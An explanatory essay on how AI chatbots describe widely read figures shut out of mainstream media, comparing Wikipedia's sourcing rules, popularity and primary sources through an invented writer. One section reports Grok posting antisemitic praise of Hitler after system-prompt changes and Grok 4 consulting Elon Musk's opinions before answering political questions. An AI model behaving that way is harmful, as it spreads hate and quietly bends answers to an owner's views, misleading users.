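# How AI models should describe people who are widely read but shut out of mainstream outlets

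## The figures in question and how a model comes to describe them

A large language model is a program that produces text after learning, from a very large collection of documents, which words tend to follow which. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and people use them much as they use an encyclopedia or a search engine, including to find out who somebody is. Most public people are easy to describe because newspapers, reference works and the person's own output roughly agree. Contested figures are harder. These are writers, podcasters and activists who have a large following but whom established media ignore, turn away or report on mainly through their critics. Established media here means large news organisations with editors, corrections policies and wide recognition among journalists and academics. Readers and newspapers describe a contested figure differently,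 but the chatbot has to produce one answer.

### Two measurements

The term applies to people who have a large audience but are shut out of established media, whether or not they are right. Their audience can be measured by newsletter subscribers, book sales and listeners. Their treatment by established media can be measured by whether newspapers review their books, editors commission articles from them and broadcasters offer them interviews, and by what share of the coverage comes from critics.

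Having a large audience and being shut out of mainstream outlets have to be treated separately, because many people with huge audiences get on well with the press. Hugo Travers, a French YouTuber known as HugoDécrypte, reaches 28% of people under 35 in France, according to *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026), a chapter of the yearly survey of news habits by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. TF1, the big French television network, is working with another YouTuber, Gaspard G, on an interview format for the 2027 election. In Britain, Dylan Page has 19 million followers on TikTok alone. The chapter documents no exclusion of any of them, so on that evidence none is a contested figure.

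Audience numbers are less reliable than they look. The Brazilian creator Felipe Neto, on the progressive left, has 80 million followers across several platforms, and a fan who follows him on two of them counts twice. Video views include repeat visits and people who watch in order to disapprove. Newspaper mentions are a poor measure of how the press treats someone, since a paper can write about a person every week without ever asking them a question. Neither measure has an agreed threshold, so whoever applies the term has to choose cut-offs. They should also date the result, because a person's position can change fast. When the Reuters Institute ran its survey, Viktor Orbán's government tightly controlled mainstream media in Hungary, and the opposition politician Péter Magyar had built much of his national profile on social media. Magyar then beat Orbán in an election.

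### How people end up outside

Some people have never had any coverage, which is weak evidence of anything, since an editor may have judged the work poor or may never have seen it. But it does mean that no outside reporter has checked their claims, so a model has no corrections or confirmations to draw on.

Someone an outlet dropped after a dispute did once pass its hiring and editing, and the dispute usually left documents, such as a public statement or a lawsuit. These documents are more useful than the bare fact of the dismissal. Outlets drop people for making things up, but also for insulting colleagues or scaring off advertisers, and only making things up bears directly on accuracy.

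Leaving by choice is even weaker evidence of being shut out, since a presenter with a loyal audience may simply earn more alone. But a resignation can be hard to tell from a dismissal. Fox News announced in April 2023 that it and Tucker Carlson, its conservative prime-time host, had agreed to part ways, and CNN parted with the anchor Don Lemon on the same day. The Reuters Institute describes both men as former anchors who moved online, partly to explore a wider range of views. Someone who reads only Fox's announcement will probably conclude that Carlson was dropped, while someone who reads only the Institute's account will conclude that he left. Carlson still has a large audience, and by June 2026 one interview on his podcast had 7.2 million views on YouTube.

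The guest in that interview was Nick Fuentes, whom the Institute introduces as "someone often described as an antisemitic white nationalist". YouTube had terminated Fuentes's own channel in February 2020 under its hate-speech policy, so the 7.2 million views came on a site that had removed him. Platforms remove people for breaking their rules, which mostly concern abuse, threats and spam and only sometimes false statements, so the stated reason for a removal matters. A removal for hate speech is evidence about how a person talks about other people, but it doesn't show whether a given factual claim of theirs is true.

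When a government shuts critics out of mainstream outlets, their exclusion is mostly evidence about the government, and it doesn't show that the critics are accurate. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, suggests that the Turkish government controls around 90% of the national media. When the Reuters Institute asked people in Turkey to name news creators, many of those named were former journalists who can no longer work freely in mainstream outlets, and the five mentioned most often are all critics of the government. In India, the two mentioned most often are Ravish Kumar and Dhruv Rathee, both critical of Narendra Modi's government, which had considerable control over television. Kumar formally left the broadcaster NDTV by choice, resigning in November 2022 while the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate, was taking it over. The Institute ranks the two men but gives no audience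 count, and its Indian sample leans towards young, urban English speakers.

State bans can also be much narrower. Padilla (2026) reported in *These women don’t trust politicians. They do trust Candace Owens* that millions of people tuned in to the American conservative commentator each week in the summer of 2026. Australia refused Owens a visa in October 2024, and its High Court upheld the refusal a year later. The refusal concerned entry to the country, so a model that described Owens as "banned in Australia" would mislead most readers.

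The phrase "excluded from the mainstream media" fits nearly all of these people, but it hardly helps a reader judge how far to believe them.

### How many people this concerns

In August 2025, 21% of US adults said they regularly got news from "news influencers", according to the *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025) from Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew had found the same share a year earlier. The figure was 38% among adults under 30, and nearly equal for Republicans (21%) and Democrats (22%). In a February 2026 survey by the Media Insight Project, a collaboration of the polling centre AP-NORC with journalism bodies, 57% of US teenagers and adults said they got at least some news from influencers or independent creators, the blog Media Confidential (2026) reported. Most of the gap probably comes from the inclusion of teenagers and from the wording, since "at least some"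 is much easier to meet than "regularly". Across 48 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 27% of people get news from creators every week. An October 2025 Reuters Institute study found that individual personalities often draw more attention than news brands on certain social and video networks.

None of these numbers is a count of contested figures. The people Germans named as creators include Jan Böhmermann, a firmly established satirist who presents a weekly show on the public broadcaster ZDF. Pew asked about people with a large following on social media, which could miss a writer who reaches readers by email. In Pew's 2024 sample, 77% of influencers had no past or present tie to a news organisation, but that includes people who never wanted one.

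Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, about four in ten used them to search for information, and 13% used them for news. Six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which means many people see a model's description of a person without opening a chatbot. Haner (2026) found in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 15% of US adults were getting news from chatbots at least sometimes by August 2026, up from 9% a year before, while 65% never did. Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% were asking chatbots about the election in October, and most of them wanted to know about candidates or issues.

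Worldwide, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The trade publication Press Gazette points out that the Institute's data show no rise in Britain or the United States, whereas Pew found an American increase. The two findings may be compatible, because Pew's 15% includes people who get news this way only "sometimes", and that group could have grown while weekly use did not. People who ask "who is this person?" may not think of it as a news question, so the four in ten who search for information are probably a better guide to how many people could ask it, though none of these surveys counted how many do.

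Two of the Institute's findings are directly relevant to contested figures. A third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a source is, and this use ranks especially high in Turkey, Hungary, Romania and Hong Kong, places with little press freedom or low trust in news. Weekly use is higher among people who call themselves very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%).

Roughly half of the people who use chatbots for news, perhaps more, do not regularly open the original source. The chatbot's sentence about a person is likely to be the only one they read. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the source. The figure for search engines was 19%, and most of the difference arises because so few people use chatbots for news. Many users are aware that chatbots make mistakes.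 Haner found that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots run into inaccurate information at least sometimes.

### Where the description comes from

Calder, a writer invented for this example, has 600,000 newsletter subscribers. No established outlet commissions him or reviews his work, which makes him a contested figure. He has published 1,200 essays, 300 of them free to read. Newspapers have run 40 articles about him, 31 of them on one dispute.

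When a user asks a language model who Calder is, the model generates an answer one word or piece of a word at a time, rather than looking him up in a stored file. Each choice depends on the text so far and on what the model learned in training. Developers, and the search tools they connect, shape the answer in four places.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, much of it from the open web. The collection could well include Calder's 300 free essays and many of the newspaper articles, but probably not the 900 essays behind his paywall. The essays show what he argues and how he writes, but they seldom contain a sentence that begins "Calder is a", because writers rarely introduce themselves to their own subscribers. News articles nearly always have such a sentence, and in 31 of 40 cases it appears next to a mention of the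 dispute. So a model could train on far more text by Calder than about him and still introduce him the way a newspaper would. This is an inference from how training works, and it would need to be tested on any particular model.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant with a particular manner and set of rules. Typically, people or other models compare possible answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the preferred answers tend to warn readers about disputed claims or avoid political adjectives, the model will tend to do the same when it describes Calder, even if nobody involved in the training has heard of him.

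The developer's standing instructions also affect how a model describes someone. The developer places this text ahead of every conversation, and users normally don't see it. The developer might use it to tell the model to avoid loaded words for living people, or to favour certain kinds of source. Rewriting it can take only an afternoon and requires no retraining, so the same model's description of Calder can change from one day to the next.

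The last stage is retrieval, in which a search system looks for documents when the question is asked and gives a few of them to the model to read. The system can't access Calder's paid essays either, and if it ranks well-known news sites highly, the pages it selects may be mostly articles about the dispute. The same model can therefore give quite different answers with search on and off.

It is hard to tell from the outside which of the four is responsible. An undated newsletter post, Silent Lunch's *A Brief Example of the Problem With Wikipedia and LLMs*, complains that Google's Gemini took its main claim about the origin of Covid-19 from Wikipedia, and blames training on Wikipedia. But a search at the time of the question would produce the same result. The post's author also argued with Gemini and ChatGPT until both softened their answers, which shows that the user's messages also affect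 the answer. Most people, as the author says, will accept the first answer without arguing.

### Two accurate sentences about Calder

The same post compares the opening lines of two Wikipedia entries. Ben Shapiro is described as an "American conservative political commentator", while Mehdi Hasan is described as a "British-American broadcaster, journalist" and the founder of a media company, with no political adjective. Silent Lunch reads this as left-wing bias across Wikipedia, but a few hand-picked entries can't support that claim. They do illustrate well how one adjective changes a reader's first impression of someone, even when everything written is true.

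The invented figures for Calder allow the same exercise:

> Calder is an essayist whose newsletter has 600,000 subscribers and who has published 1,200 essays.

> Calder publishes a newsletter. Of the 40 newspaper articles about him, 31 are about a single dispute.

Both sentences are factually accurate. "Essayist" places him among writers, while "newsletter publisher" makes him sound like someone who runs a business. The first sentence mentions his large readership but leaves out the dispute, and the second does the reverse.

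Joining the two sentences doesn't help much, because something still has to come first and only one noun fits comfortably after "Calder is". Even the conjunction matters, since "has 600,000 subscribers *but* is known to newspapers mainly for a dispute" sounds more critical than it would with "and". The hardest part is deciding how much space to give the dispute. It fills 78% of the newspaper articles, which reflects what journalists found interesting, but the figures don't show whether it comes up in two of the 1,200 essays or in half of them. It might deserve most of a short description or a single clause, depending on whether the standard is press coverage, the size of the readership or Calder's own writing.

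## Choosing a standard: established media, popularity or primary sources

A developer could use one of three standards to decide how much room Calder's dispute deserves. The model could describe people the way established media do, giving each part of the story about as much space as those outlets gave it. It could go by popularity, giving a writer with a huge readership a prominent description built around what readers value in the work. Or it could work from primary sources, meaning the person's own writing and speech, along with original records such as court rulings, datasets and contracts. Wikipedia has followed something like the first standard for years, and in 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried something close to the opposite.

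### How Wikipedia applies the established-media rule

The case for established media is that an editor reads the draft and can ask the reporter for evidence, the paper publishes corrections, and a person it defames can sue. Defamation law covers newsletter writers too, but a writer working alone has no editor to catch false statements before publication. Wikipedia's volunteers rank sources on similar grounds. Under their verifiability policy as of April 2024, the best sources have a professional structure for checking facts, legal issues and arguments, and closer checking makes a source more reliable.

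Wikipedia, which is also training text for most language models, turns this preference into detailed rules. Its neutrality policy requires editors to represent fairly and proportionately all the significant views that reliable sources have published. Under the rule of due weight, a view gets space according to its prominence in those sources, not by how many ordinary people hold it. A view with only a tiny following stays out of general articles even if someone can prove it. Editors can depart somewhat from the raw proportions, because the policy also warns that accurate news reports about one event can take up more of an article than the event deserves.

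Editors have kept a public list of outlets since 2018, sorted into five grades, to avoid repeating the same arguments. They rate the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Daily Telegraph* and the left-wing magazine *The Nation* as generally reliable. The conservative *National Review* and the liberal *Salon* are in a middle grade. The right-wing Daily Wire and the left-wing Daily Kos are rated generally unreliable, and editors should never use them for information about a living person. The next grade down is for deprecated outlets, including the *Daily Mail*, Newsmax, Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone, which editors can cite for little more than uncontroversial facts about the outlets themselves. The lowest grade is a spam blacklist, which includes the Hindu nationalist site OpIndia. Officially, the list doesn't approve or ban anything in advance.

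Wikipedia's limits on self-published material affect contested figures most. Editors can't normally cite newsletters, personal blogs or social media posts. They can cite those written by experts whose work in the field has already appeared with independent publishers, but not as sources about other living people. In May 2024, Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons listed five conditions under which someone's own writing can support statements about that person. The writing must be authentic, must not be unduly self-serving, and must not make claims about third parties or about events unconnected with the writer. The article must also not be based mainly on it.

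The same policy protects the people described. Editors have to leave out an allegation unless they find it in several reliable, independent sources, and if they include it, they also have to include the person's denial. They may use a contentious label, such as "extremist", only where reliable sources commonly describe the person that way.

These rules work well for a politician whom dozens of papers cover from different angles, but they can fail for a contested figure. If every reliable outlet ignores a writer, that writer can't have an article, however many readers they have. If outlets cover the writer through critics, those critics determine how much weight each view gets in the article. The verifiability policy also lists warning signs that a claim is extraordinary and needs special care, including supporters who allege a conspiracy to silence them. This is sensible advice about miracle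 cures, but it makes writers whom outlets really have shut out less believable when they say so.

Shared blind spots are a more ordinary problem. Reporters at different papers often have similar backgrounds, call the same experts and rewrite one another's stories, so forty articles may contain the work of three or four people. Wikipedia editors have to watch for newspapers that copy a line from Wikipedia and are then cited as proof of it. What counts as established also depends on the country. Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, and a model that treated the largest Turkish outlets as authoritative would describe the government's critics largely in the government's terms. Wikipedia requires sources to be independent as well as established, which helps in Turkey but doesn't correct blind spots that independent papers share.

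### Larry Sanger's objection

Larry Sanger founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales in 2001, left in 2002 and has since become one of its best-known critics. He asks in *Revive the original neutrality policy* whether editors have made neutrality depend on an earlier decision about which sources are reliable. People with different worldviews disagree about that decision, so making it first settles much of the result before anyone has compared their views. The reasoning is even more circular for contested figures, because the outlet that dropped someone may also be the source used to describe them.

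Sanger would go back to the policy he drafted in January 2002, under which an article must not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". He objects that Wikipedia called Dinesh D'Souza, a right-wing American commentator and filmmaker, a conspiracy theorist without attributing the term to anyone. He also objects that its article on Candace Owens said she promoted misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines without explaining how she would respond. Both are reasonable complaints about attribution. But he makes the same complaint about Wikipedia saying that Donald Trump made many false and misleading statements, because Trump and many of his supporters would disagree. Whether a statement is false can often be checked. If denying a fact were enough to make it a matter of opinion, anyone could have a correction removed from their own biography by disputing it.

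In *Abolish source blacklists*, Sanger argues that the list of outlets keeps out stories that disfavoured outlets report first, such as the one about Hunter Biden's laptop, until approved papers accept them. He wants editors to scrap the list, cite far more widely and attribute disputed views to whoever holds them. He calls the approved outlets progressive and names seven, but he leaves out the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph*, and he doesn't mention that editors have demoted left-wing sites too. The lower grades may still contain more right-wing outlets than left-wing ones, but that would show bias only if the demoted outlets were as accurate as the approved ones. Sanger cites a few stories the demoted outlets got right but doesn't compare error rates.

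Sanger accepts that no encyclopedia can represent every view, since "there are many cranks in the world", so his rule also requires someone to decide who is a crank.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that a source's reliability can be judged from its record. Anyone can count an outlet's errors and retractions without agreeing with its politics. When Wikipedia editors deprecated the *Daily Mail* in 2017, supporters cited poor fact-checking and fabrication, claims that outsiders can check. Ratings can also vary by topic. In June 2024, Wikipedia downgraded the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation that tracks antisemitism, as a source on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but still rated it generally reliable on American hate groups. A model could likewise trust a newspaper's court reporting but discount its verdict on a columnist it had sacked. The reply is weaker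 on proportion, because an outlet can get every sentence right and still cover only one aspect of a subject.

### The ban

Sanger returned to Wikipedia in autumn 2025 and proposed WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, a group of editors who would bring in more viewpoints. While other editors were debating whether to recognise it, he linked to the debate on X, where he had roughly 90,000 followers. Wikipedians call this canvassing, and their rules forbid it because outsiders can easily outnumber the few dozen regulars in a discussion.

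On 22 June 2026 the Wikipedia community banned Sanger. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026), a report in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reproduces the reasons given by the editor who closed the discussion. Participants generally agreed that Sanger had canvassed and wasn't there to build the encyclopedia, and many worried that his actions amounted to calls for "outing", or exposing the identities of anonymous editors. Some wanted a milder penalty that would have limited him to working on articles, but they did not reach a consensus.

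Defenders of the ban distinguish Sanger's conduct from the group he proposed. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* and Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) both point out that proposing the group broke no rule. Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer administrator, told 404 Media about warning Sanger two months earlier for similar behaviour. In a *New York Times* report reprinted in DT Next's *Editing ban*, Dariusz Jemielniak, a former trustee of the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, complained that Sanger came back and "wasn't editing, he just started to boss around".

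Bandler (2026) reported in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* that Sanger denies canvassing. Sanger called the discussion a kangaroo court with no formal charges and no separation between prosecutor and judge. An administrator did impose the ban before the required 72 hours were up, and it was lifted for a while before a second administrator reinstated it. One editor, commenting under the report by Bri and colleagues, argued that Sanger was punished for what people feared he might do. Another wrote that he had voted for the ban because Sanger was making credible threats to individual editors.

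Sanger's post, a primary source, settles part of this. He did link to a live discussion, and he didn't ask anybody to vote. When a follower asked whether it was still possible to join, he replied that answering "one way or another" might get him blocked, which suggests he knew about the rule. Whether this deserved a permanent ban is a matter of judgement, and the ban doesn't affect whether his criticism of the source list is right.

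In its headline, the *New York Post* said a left-leaning site had blocked its founder after he campaigned to make it more balanced. Wikipedia's editors rate the *Post* as generally unreliable on everything except entertainment. An article that followed their ratings would leave out one of the accounts most favorable to Sanger, and the people choosing its sources would belong to the community that banned him. The effect is probably small here, because 404 Media and the *New York Times* both printed his statement. A less famous person whom reporters never ask for comment would not have that protection.

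### Telling a model to distrust the press

Musk shares Sanger's complaint, and his company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers questions on X. In May 2025 xAI published Grok's standing instructions, something few large AI companies do. TechYes quoted one line: "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that by early July the instructions went further and told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". For controversial questions, the new instructions also told it to look for sources representing all parties, and to make politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them.

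The May line is ordinary scepticism, while the July line has Grok prejudge the media, though only its "subjective viewpoints". Applied literally to a contested figure, the July line would lead Grok to discount a newspaper's opinion that the person is dangerous and keep its report of a court ruling, which is a defensible way to read the news. But the line names only the media, even though the person's own podcast and their fans' posts are full of subjective viewpoints too.

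The *New York Times* tested the effect of such changes by putting 41 political questions from the polling organisation NORC to Grok under the different sets of instructions that xAI had used over time. By 11 July, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* adds that a version sold to businesses, without these instructions, gave more neutral answers, like those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Because xAI changed several lines at once, the test can't show how much of the movement came from the line about the media.

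One of the questions was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In May, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". Under the early July instructions, it answered that data linked the left with more violent incidents. Musk had complained in June about a different answer, that right-wing violence tends to be more deadly, which several studies support. One side can be responsible for more incidents and the other for more deaths, and distrust of newspapers doesn't help a model choose which to count.

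On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as blaming a code update, made late on 7 July, that brought discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced a statement in which xAI said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible. The company named three, and the line about media bias was not among them. The first told Grok to be blunt and not worry about offending the politically correct, the second to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

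None of the three lines mentions the media. But xAI was investigating itself, and Willison noticed that the line about bluntness isn't in the history of the instructions it had published, so outsiders can't fully check the explanation. The July failures are weak evidence about whether a model should trust newspapers, but much better evidence that a line meant to change a chatbot's tone can change what it claims.

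xAI kept adjusting. On 11 July it told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and on 15 July it went back to an earlier version. Meanwhile Grok 4, the newest model, turned out to be looking up Musk's opinions before answering questions about abortion, immigration and free speech, The Decoder reported, although nothing in its instructions told it to. A model that marks down newspapers still has to rely on somebody, and here it relied on the owner of the company.

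Musk later launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, as a rival to Wikipedia. 404 Media calls it highly flawed, and Wikipedia's editors list it as a deprecated source. A search for a contested figure can now turn up two encyclopedia entries with different sourcing rules. If both make the same claim, the model has to check whether they took it from the same article before treating the second as confirmation.

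### Going by the audience

If newspapers and company owners are both poor judges, the model could turn to readers. The hundreds of thousands of people who keep opening someone's essays have seen more of the work than most of the reporters who cover it, and they far outnumber the few dozen editors who decide what gets reviewed. Due weight ignores their judgement as if it were worthless. A description that never mentioned why people read Calder would also fail the person asking, who quite likely heard of him from one of those readers.

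But people read things for many reasons besides accuracy. For example, X had a tab of news summaries that Grok wrote from popular posts on the site. The summaries captured public sentiment well, according to Columbia Journalism Review, but they also created and spread false news stories. That was an early version of Grok, and a newer model might catch more of the errors, but it would have to check the posts against something other than their popularity.

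Reach is also easy to fake. Automated accounts can inflate a follower count, and a newsletter's subscriber total usually comes from its author, who has an incentive to round up and to count people who no longer read it. Real followers can also distort outcomes. Wikipedia bans canvassing because someone with 90,000 followers can send enough of them to a discussion to change its result, and a model that relied on online popularity would reward the same tactic.

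The amount of text about a subject does not show what the public thinks. In a July 2025 post reproduced by Maginative, Musk complained that there was far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense online because "The right doesn't write very much!" Whether or not he is right about the politics, people who write a lot are better represented in a model's training text than people who only read.

A defender of the popularity rule can give up the claim about truth and keep the rest. Audience size is good evidence that a person is worth describing, and it belongs in the description if the model says where the number came from. The description can also include what readers praise, as long as it attributes the praise to them.

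### Going by the person's own words

A model that works from primary sources doesn't have to trust either group. Critics paraphrase, often from one another, and each retelling can make a claim a little more extreme. A model that reads the original essay can report what the writer argued, including qualifications that a hostile article left out and insults that a friendly one omitted. Similarly, it can read the judgment in a lawsuit to find out what the court decided, since both sides may have claimed victory.

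However, people tend to describe themselves favorably. Sanger doubts that D'Souza would call himself a conspiracy theorist, and he is surely right, but hardly anyone would, even when the term fits. A model that accepted only self-descriptions would describe many conspiracy theorists as independent thinkers or fearless investigators.

xAI briefly gave its own chatbot this privilege. After the July incident, Grok could search the web for its own name, find the coverage and give its surname as Hitler. The company's fix, which Willison (2025) quoted, was an instruction that outside sources about Grok's identity "cannot be trusted" and that Grok should rely on what it already knew about itself. There was a practical reason for this, since a few days of terrible posts had taken over the search results. Many contested figures would say the same about the worst week of their careers and would be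 glad of such an instruction. But those weeks did happen, and a description based only on the person's own account could leave them out.

Quotation can mislead in the other direction too. Someone who has published for ten years has almost certainly written some lines that sound monstrous out of context and others that sound saintly, so a model can use genuine quotations to portray them in nearly any way. Original records also need care. Wikipedia's policy on living people forbids editors from using trial transcripts and other court records to support claims about a person, presumably because amateurs misread them or find a record for someone else with the same name.

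Some of these problems have remedies. Before choosing a quotation, the model can read all of the work or a random sample of it, and it can include the sentences on either side of the quotation. It can also check writers' descriptions of themselves against their conduct. If a writer claims to correct every mistake, for example, the model can look for published corrections. These checks don't show whether the essays are right, so the model also has to look at evidence about their subject matter.

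### Whether a neutral standard exists

Some people would say that looking for the right standard is a mistake because no description can be neutral. They would argue that any description leaves out nearly everything about a person, so the writer has to judge what is important, and no such judgement is shared by everyone. Sanger accepts a mild form of this argument, that a text is neutral only relative to a particular range of opinions, which he calls its scope. An encyclopedia of American politics can treat gun ownership as a civil right, because the US Constitution makes it one, but the same wording would look biased in an encyclopedia of British politics.

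The scope argument applies strongly to chatbots, because a printed encyclopedia can state on its cover which country it is about, while a chatbot answers questions about an Indian journalist for readers in both Delhi and Denver. The argument also points to a weakness in the finding that Grok was "more neutral" without xAI's instructions. If "neutral" means close to ChatGPT and Gemini, the comparison can't detect a bias that all three share.

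Some descriptions are still better than others. Calder has 600,000 subscribers in this invented example, so a description that gave him 60,000 would be wrong from every point of view, as would one that attributed an opponent's words to him. People who agree about very little can often agree that a particular sentence is unfair. But a model can't prove that its choice of emphasis is correct, which is a good reason to admit that it made one.

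A related view is that neutrality consists in disclosure. Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses* summarises Sanger's proposal that Wikipedia allow several competing articles on a subject, each written within a declared framework and aiming to be neutral within it. A chatbot could more simply tell readers, in one sentence, that its account of Calder comes mostly from newspaper articles about a dispute, so that sceptical readers can give the account less weight.

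Disclosure is worth adding to any of the standards, but it can't replace one. Someone still has to decide which framework the chatbot uses by default, because most users won't pick one. Competing articles suit an encyclopedia reader, who can open two of them, better than a chatbot user who wants two sentences. A model can also accurately disclose a bad selection of sources. The usefulness of naming sources depends on people checking them, and many people who get news from chatbots don't regularly open the original.

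### Dividing the question

Splitting "who is this person?" into smaller questions resolves much of the disagreement, because each of the three standards is useful for one of those questions and poor for the rest. Newspapers are poor evidence of what Calder thinks, Calder is a poor judge of whether he is right, and his subscriber count is evidence of neither. A divided standard uses a different kind of evidence for each question, as the table shows with the invented figures for Calder.

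| Question | Evidence to use | What there is on Calder | What the model would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does he say? | His own essays | 300 free essays | The 900 essays behind the paywall |
| Is it true? | Data, rulings and research on the subject | Varies from claim to claim | Checks of claims that nobody has examined |
| What do others make of him? | A broad sample of critics and admirers | 40 newspaper articles, 31 of them on one dispute | Admirers who explain themselves in public |
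| How many people read him? | Audience data | 600,000 subscribers | An independent count, and a figure for how many open the emails |

Each of the three standards would produce a different description of Calder. Under the established-media rule, a strict reading of due weight would devote about three-quarters of the description to the dispute and draw the rest from the other nine articles. An editor could cite the warning about isolated events to shorten the coverage of the dispute, but would have little independent material to replace it, since Calder's essays can't be the main basis of the article. A description based on popularity would open with his 600,000 subscribers and whatever his fans like best, and might not mention the dispute. A model that used only primary sources would describe the arguments of the 300 free essays. Those are a quarter of the total and probably unrepresentative,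 because writers often give away the pieces they expect to attract new subscribers.

The divided standard works better than any of these when the dispute is about a fact. Suppose the 31 articles accuse Calder of misquoting a medical study. The model can compare his essay with the study. If he misquoted it, the description can include the error, even if his readers don't care about it. If he quoted it correctly, the accusation is wrong no matter how many articles repeat it. Either way, the model doesn't have to decide whether newspapers in general are trustworthy.

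If the essay is behind the paywall, the model has only the newspapers' quotation from it and perhaps Calder's reply, so it must again weigh one party's word against the other's. If the complaint is that the essay was cruel to a bereaved family, no dataset can settle it, and it belongs under what others make of him. The model has a poor sample of those opinions, because the critics wrote for newspapers and the admirers mostly pressed "like" or renewed their subscriptions. Quoting one critic and one admirer would suggest an even split that nobody has measured, but quoting them in proportion to what is in print would bring back the 31 out of 40.

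Calder's accusations against other people are another difficulty. His essay is the best possible evidence that he called an opponent a fraud, but a model that reports this passes the accusation on to people who had never heard it. Wikipedia avoids this problem by barring editors from using a person's own writing for claims about third parties. The divided standard would need a similar exception, although that would leave out something that may be typical of how he writes.

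Even a model that had every essay, could check facts perfectly and had a fair survey of readers would have to decide which of Calder's claims to check. If it checks only those that critics have challenged, he will look less accurate than a columnist whom nobody has challenged. A random sample of his claims would be fairer, but it could easily miss the one error that did real damage. The divided standard also has no rule for which of the four answers the description should open with.

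## Finding out what the model says without searching, and why

Whichever standard a developer chooses, the model has already learned some description of Calder in training. Even when the chatbot can search, that description can affect which words it searches for and how it fills in what the pages it finds leave out. Anyone can find out what the description is in an afternoon, but explaining where it came from is much harder because the big AI companies keep most of their training text secret.

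### Asking the same question fifty times

The tester first switches search off. Chatbot apps often have a setting for this, but an app also adds the developer's standing instructions and may carry over details from earlier conversations. Programmers can avoid most of this by using the developer interface with no instructions and no search tool. Either way, the tester should start a new conversation for each question and record the date and the exact model version.

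The question should be a plain "Who is Calder?" The model picks its words partly at random, so one answer shows little, and fifty are a reasonable minimum. If 30 of the 50 answers mention the dispute (an invented result, like everything else about Calder), the true rate is probably between 46% and 74%. A tester who needs a more exact figure has to ask a few hundred times.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. "What is Calder known for?" can lead the model to name a scandal, and "Tell me about the essayist Calder" supplies the noun that the tester wants to see the model choose for itself. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) had the same problem when they measured models' political opinions for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They put each political statement to a model in six phrasings, under 12 instructions, and took 30 answers for each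 combination, or 2,160 per statement. Five or six wordings are probably enough for one person, as long as the tester reports the results for each wording separately.

The tester records the noun that follows "Calder is" in each answer, any accusation, and whether the model attributes it to anyone. Omissions are easy to overlook, so it helps to list in advance what a fair answer would contain, such as the 600,000 subscribers and the main subjects of the essays. Answers in which the model doesn't recognise the name also count as results.

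Details that change from one answer to the next, such as three different birthplaces, are probably made up. A repeated detail may still be false, because the model could have learned a common error or could be guessing the same thing about everybody. One test for such guessing is to ask about an invented newsletter writer. If the model calls that person "controversial" too, the word probably comes from what it has learned about newsletter writers in general. Asking the model to explain its word choice is much less useful, because it generates the explanation in the same way as the description and can't consult a record of its training.

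### Looking for the name in open collections

The next step is to look for Calder in the training text. Outsiders can't do this for ChatGPT or Gemini, but several groups have published the text their models were trained on, and researchers have built tools for searching some of these collections. Ceron and colleagues mention a search engine for ROOTS, the training text of an open model called BLOOM, and a method for searching and counting across other large collections. The tester counts the documents that name Calder, sorts them by who wrote them, and notes the words next to his name. The tester needs to search the whole collection, because a random sample of a few hundred thousand documents out of billions could easily include none that mention him.

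If "provocateur" often appears next to Calder's name in the open collections and a commercial model keeps using the word, training text is a plausible explanation. This is still a guess, because the company may have used other text, but many collections draw on the same web archive, so they probably overlap a good deal.

A fully open model allows a better test. The developers of Olmo 3 released its pretraining text, much of its post-training text, and copies of the model saved at different stages. The tester can give the earliest copy the words "Calder is" and let it finish the sentence, then ask the later copies the ordinary question. An accusation that appears in the earliest copy must come from pretraining, while one that appears only in later copies points to post-training. However, the Olmo 3 model that Ceron and colleagues studied is small, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable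 numbers that store what a model has learned), and it may contain no information about a writer whom a large commercial model describes in detail.

### What gets into the training text

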